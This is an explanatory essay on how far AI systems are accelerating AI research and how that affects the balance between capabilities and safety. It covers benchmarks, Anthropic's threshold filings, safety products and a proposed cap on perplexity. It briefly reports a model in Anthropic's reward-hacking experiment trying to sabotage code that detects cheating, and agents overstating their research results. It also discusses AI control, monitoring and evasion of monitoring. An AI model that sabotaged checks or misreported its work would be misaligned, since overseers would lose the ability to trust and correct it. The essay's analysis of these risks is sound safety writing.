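Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, describes how speeding up one part of a process affects the whole. If coding is half the work and becomes eight times as fast, research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only be twice as fast. Anthropic has already found that work that used to wait for someone to write code is now held up by human review of that code.

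The company also measures overall progress, and those figures are much lower. Its safety policy sets a threshold at AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have at the earlier pace. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the unredacted version. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than its models had produced the speed-up in 2025, though it thought the models had helped sustain the faster pace since then.

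### Tests of research skill

Controlled tests show more clearly which parts of research AI can do. In one test, which Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The task suits AI very well because the goal is fixed and the result is scored by timing the code.

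*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill close to judgment by having models design experiments for eight AI research problems and draw conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model, so a model couldn't do better just by being a better programmer. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The models' efficiency has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

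The models progressed quickly in a skill many people thought would remain human for longer. But the problems were easy to check and small enough for a single graphics processor, and the researchers chose them in advance. The models' gains came from tuning known methods, not from new ideas.

AI did much worse when it had to find the new idea itself. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already seen the human method. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two questions from unpublished research. The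 agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

Choosing what to work on also seems hard for AI models. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), six models proposed experiments based on seven recent papers about language processing, and ranked them before anyone knew the outcomes. Another AI then attempted all 415 experiments. AI judges considered 194 of them sound, valuable and new, though only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. There was little evidence that the rankings helped, since the models' top-ranked experiments did no measurably better than the ones they had written down first.

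Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own records. Its researchers identified 129 moments when a staff member had chosen a poor next step, and asked Claude models what to do from the same point. A second copy of Claude, given the outcome of the work, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the staff member's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the staff member had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

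These results support the claim that clear feedback matters, but they also limit the argument about coding. Coding skill has automated much of the labour in capabilities research, but much less of the choice of direction. Anthropic replies that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that big new ideas come years apart. If so, AI could speed up capabilities research a good deal without ever producing original ideas.

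### The same skills in safety research

Safety researchers write code too, and in at least one case AI did their work very well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents the problem of how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The lower benchmark was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the upper one was how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. The score was

(result − lower) / (upper − lower)

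Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents' method also didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, where it would be needed.

Models are worse at judging safety proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) assembled 92 pairs of safety research proposals on which experienced researchers had strong views. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which, with only 92 pairs, is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

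*TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills, so comparing their results does not show that AI is better at capabilities research than at safety research. In *TasteVal* a model can run an experiment and look at the result, whereas in *TASTE* it has to predict which proposal researchers will prefer. Models' rankings were also poor in Kanke's study, which concerned ordinary language research. Models may therefore be weak at judging research before seeing any results, whatever the research is for. A fair comparison would give models matched safety and capabilities problems with equally good scoring.

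Some safety work may gain more from cheap AI labour than capabilities research does. In Wehner's scores, safety research is much less limited by computing power, and two safety areas (interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities) have the shortest tasks of all ten areas. Quantity can also make up for quality in some safety work. Another commenter noted that AI control researchers could use large numbers of examples of an attacker hiding a back door in code, even if the examples would fool only an amateur. By contrast, many mediocre ideas for improving pretraining would probably be useless.

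Coding skill does help safety research, but researchers also have to be able to trust what the AI produces. In Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, the model sometimes tried to sabotage code for detecting cheating. Errors can also be harder to notice in safety research, where a faulty result may look like good news, than in capabilities research, where it usually shows up as a low score. Even if both kinds of research became ten times faster, people would have a tenth of the time to understand the results or pass laws.

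### "Closing the loop" at Anthropic

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI agents to build and train their own successors. If that reading is correct, Anthropic's commercial reason to automate research goes well beyond selling coding tools.

In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. Zinner explains that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the company's July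 models had crossed the threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

Relying on expectations makes sense here because faster progress shows up in test results only after the research behind it is over. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check its forecasts. Anthropic redacted some of them from METR's published assessment, saying they could help competitors.

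Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". *Recursive self-improvement* is another name for the closed loop. The prospectus warns, however, that Anthropic may lose sight of some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work, and that these processes could become hard for any group of people to understand and control.

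The company plans to record all critical AI development and have AI systems search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AIs. People can't read everything when each engineer merges eight times as much code. An automatic Claude reviewer already checks proposed changes, and in a retrospective test it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's chat service. That is useful, but much of the human oversight would consist of trusting one AI's report about another.

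### When safety costs the most

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes the danger in terms of a *safety tax*, the extra investment developers need to make to stay safe at a given level of capability. Progress in most technologies doesn't change people's ability to make that investment. Better solar panels, for example, don't help anyone do safety research or negotiate treaties. AI might help with both, so the order in which it learns different kinds of work affects how large the tax becomes.

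Suppose a laboratory needs to spend 20% of its research effort on safety to keep pace with its capabilities. If AI then makes capabilities research ten times faster and safety research only twice as fast, the laboratory has to spend about 56% to keep the same balance. If the speed-ups are reversed, about 5% is enough. These numbers are invented, but they show that a reasonable safety budget could quickly become inadequate.

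Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superhuman. AI systems about as capable as people would struggle to build an independent base of power, since the laboratories would still control the computers and could watch for trouble. Strongly superhuman AI would arrive after researchers had learned a lot about supervising such systems, and it could probably speed up safety research as easily as anything else. Between these levels, AI might be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others. Capabilities are then more likely to advance faster than safety because they are easier to measure.

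The most speculative part of this account is the low tax at the far end, which assumes that AI will become good at questions without clear answers, such as what people would approve of if they understood more, and that somebody will have borne the higher tax along the way. But the account gives a reason not to judge the order by today's models alone.

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of differential development, which is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that reduce the danger. He argued that people may be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive even if they can't stop any of them for good. In AI research, the two kinds are hard to tell apart because a better way to find faults in a model is also a better way to improve it. Wehner accepts that several of his own proposals might accidentally speed up capabilities.

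### Products, public money and early access

If demand directs research, one way to direct it toward safety is to sell safety products. Hobbhahn argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that some tools can be profitable and also make future AI safer. His organisation, Apollo Research, is building software to monitor and restrict coding agents. Other examples include Goodfire's interpretability tools and Gray Swan's attacks on models to find their weaknesses. Hobbhahn thinks agent monitoring is the best example, because businesses everywhere want to know what their agents are doing and a good monitor can be adapted to new kinds of failure.

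The market could be large. Hobbhahn notes that the computer security market is about 5–10% the size of the wider IT market. The same share of 2026 spending on AI coding tools would be $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion. Customers would also supply examples of real failures, which a small research group can't easily collect.

Customers may pay to stop an agent leaking their files but not to find out whether a future model is hiding its aims until it can act on them. Hobbhahn replies that the problems overlap, since access controls that stop a dishonest employee also restrain a misaligned AI. That argument is persuasive for monitoring and computer security but much less so for alignment theory. Wehner gives alignment theory an incentive score of 1.9 out of 10, compared with 4.6 for AI control and 5.4 for tests of dangerous capabilities. Customers would mostly pay for the safety research that is already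 easiest to automate. Hobbhahn also warns that a company can be "pulled sideways" toward short-term profit, as happened to some firms that sold cognitive architectures.

In Wehner's model, making safety research as commercially attractive as capabilities research would close only about a quarter of the gap between them, while giving it equally good feedback would close nearly all of it. This favours spending public money on datasets and graders over prizes or purchase commitments. AlphaFold is an encouraging precedent, because public money funded both the protein database and the contest that made progress measurable. Wehner suggests funding records of failed experiments, as well as models with deliberately planted faults that researchers can use to test their detection methods. However, some safety questions may never have a good grader, and a bad one would reward research that only looks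 safe. Funders may have to keep paying human researchers to work on those questions.

Wehner proposes a less demanding policy of early access, in which a company would use each new model only for safety research for a month before applying it to capabilities. If research efficiency keeps doubling every three months, as in *TasteVal*, safety researchers would have a model about 26% more efficient than the one used for capabilities. That advantage is modest, and the delay may be hard to enforce when the same engineers and tools serve both kinds of work. Reserving a fixed share of computing power for safety would give a longer-lasting advantage and be easier to check. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how they divide up their computing power, how much of their research AI does, and how well people oversee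 it.

### A limit on perplexity

The remaining option is to slow capabilities directly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that laboratories agree on shared limits based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity is

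e^L

where L is the average of −log *p* that developers minimise in pretraining, also called the loss. A model that gives each true next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower one.

Pachocki published pretraining loss figures for OpenAI's models to start the discussion. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This counts somewhat against Wehner's forecast, which put pretraining last among the capabilities areas. However, it doesn't show that AI caused the improvement, and the test text came from OpenAI's code, so the result may reflect progress in coding more than in prediction generally.

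Kaplan welcomed the proposal but had three objections. One is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on a general index of capability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit would have stopped the less capable model first. Another objection is that a company could easily make its perplexity look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some words that appear in the text.

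Kaplan's third objection matters most for the order of maturation. If laboratories can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning tasks and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Customers' wishes probably also influence reinforcement learning more than other stages of training. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore tie progress more closely to what sells and encourage the training most likely to teach reward hacking.

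The limit would probably still slow progress overall. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, the limit could at most halve the pace. With more money going into reinforcement learning, the slowdown might be smaller.

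Larsen and colleagues support a limit on perplexity even though it would only partly slow progress, because they think that is better than nothing. They would like the limit to cover research on better training algorithms too. Otherwise, laboratories could save up discoveries and use them all at once when the limit rises, or someone could steal them. They also think further training could plausibly turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a limit on perplexity would come too late to stop AI from speeding up its own development.

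Kaplan would add three other measures to perplexity: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would be harder to get around, but laboratories would still have to trust one another. Anthropic says it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out most such steps by Anthropic alone. Inspectors would also need to see how each company used its computing power, so they could tell whether it had used a pause for safety research or moved its chips to reinforcement learning.
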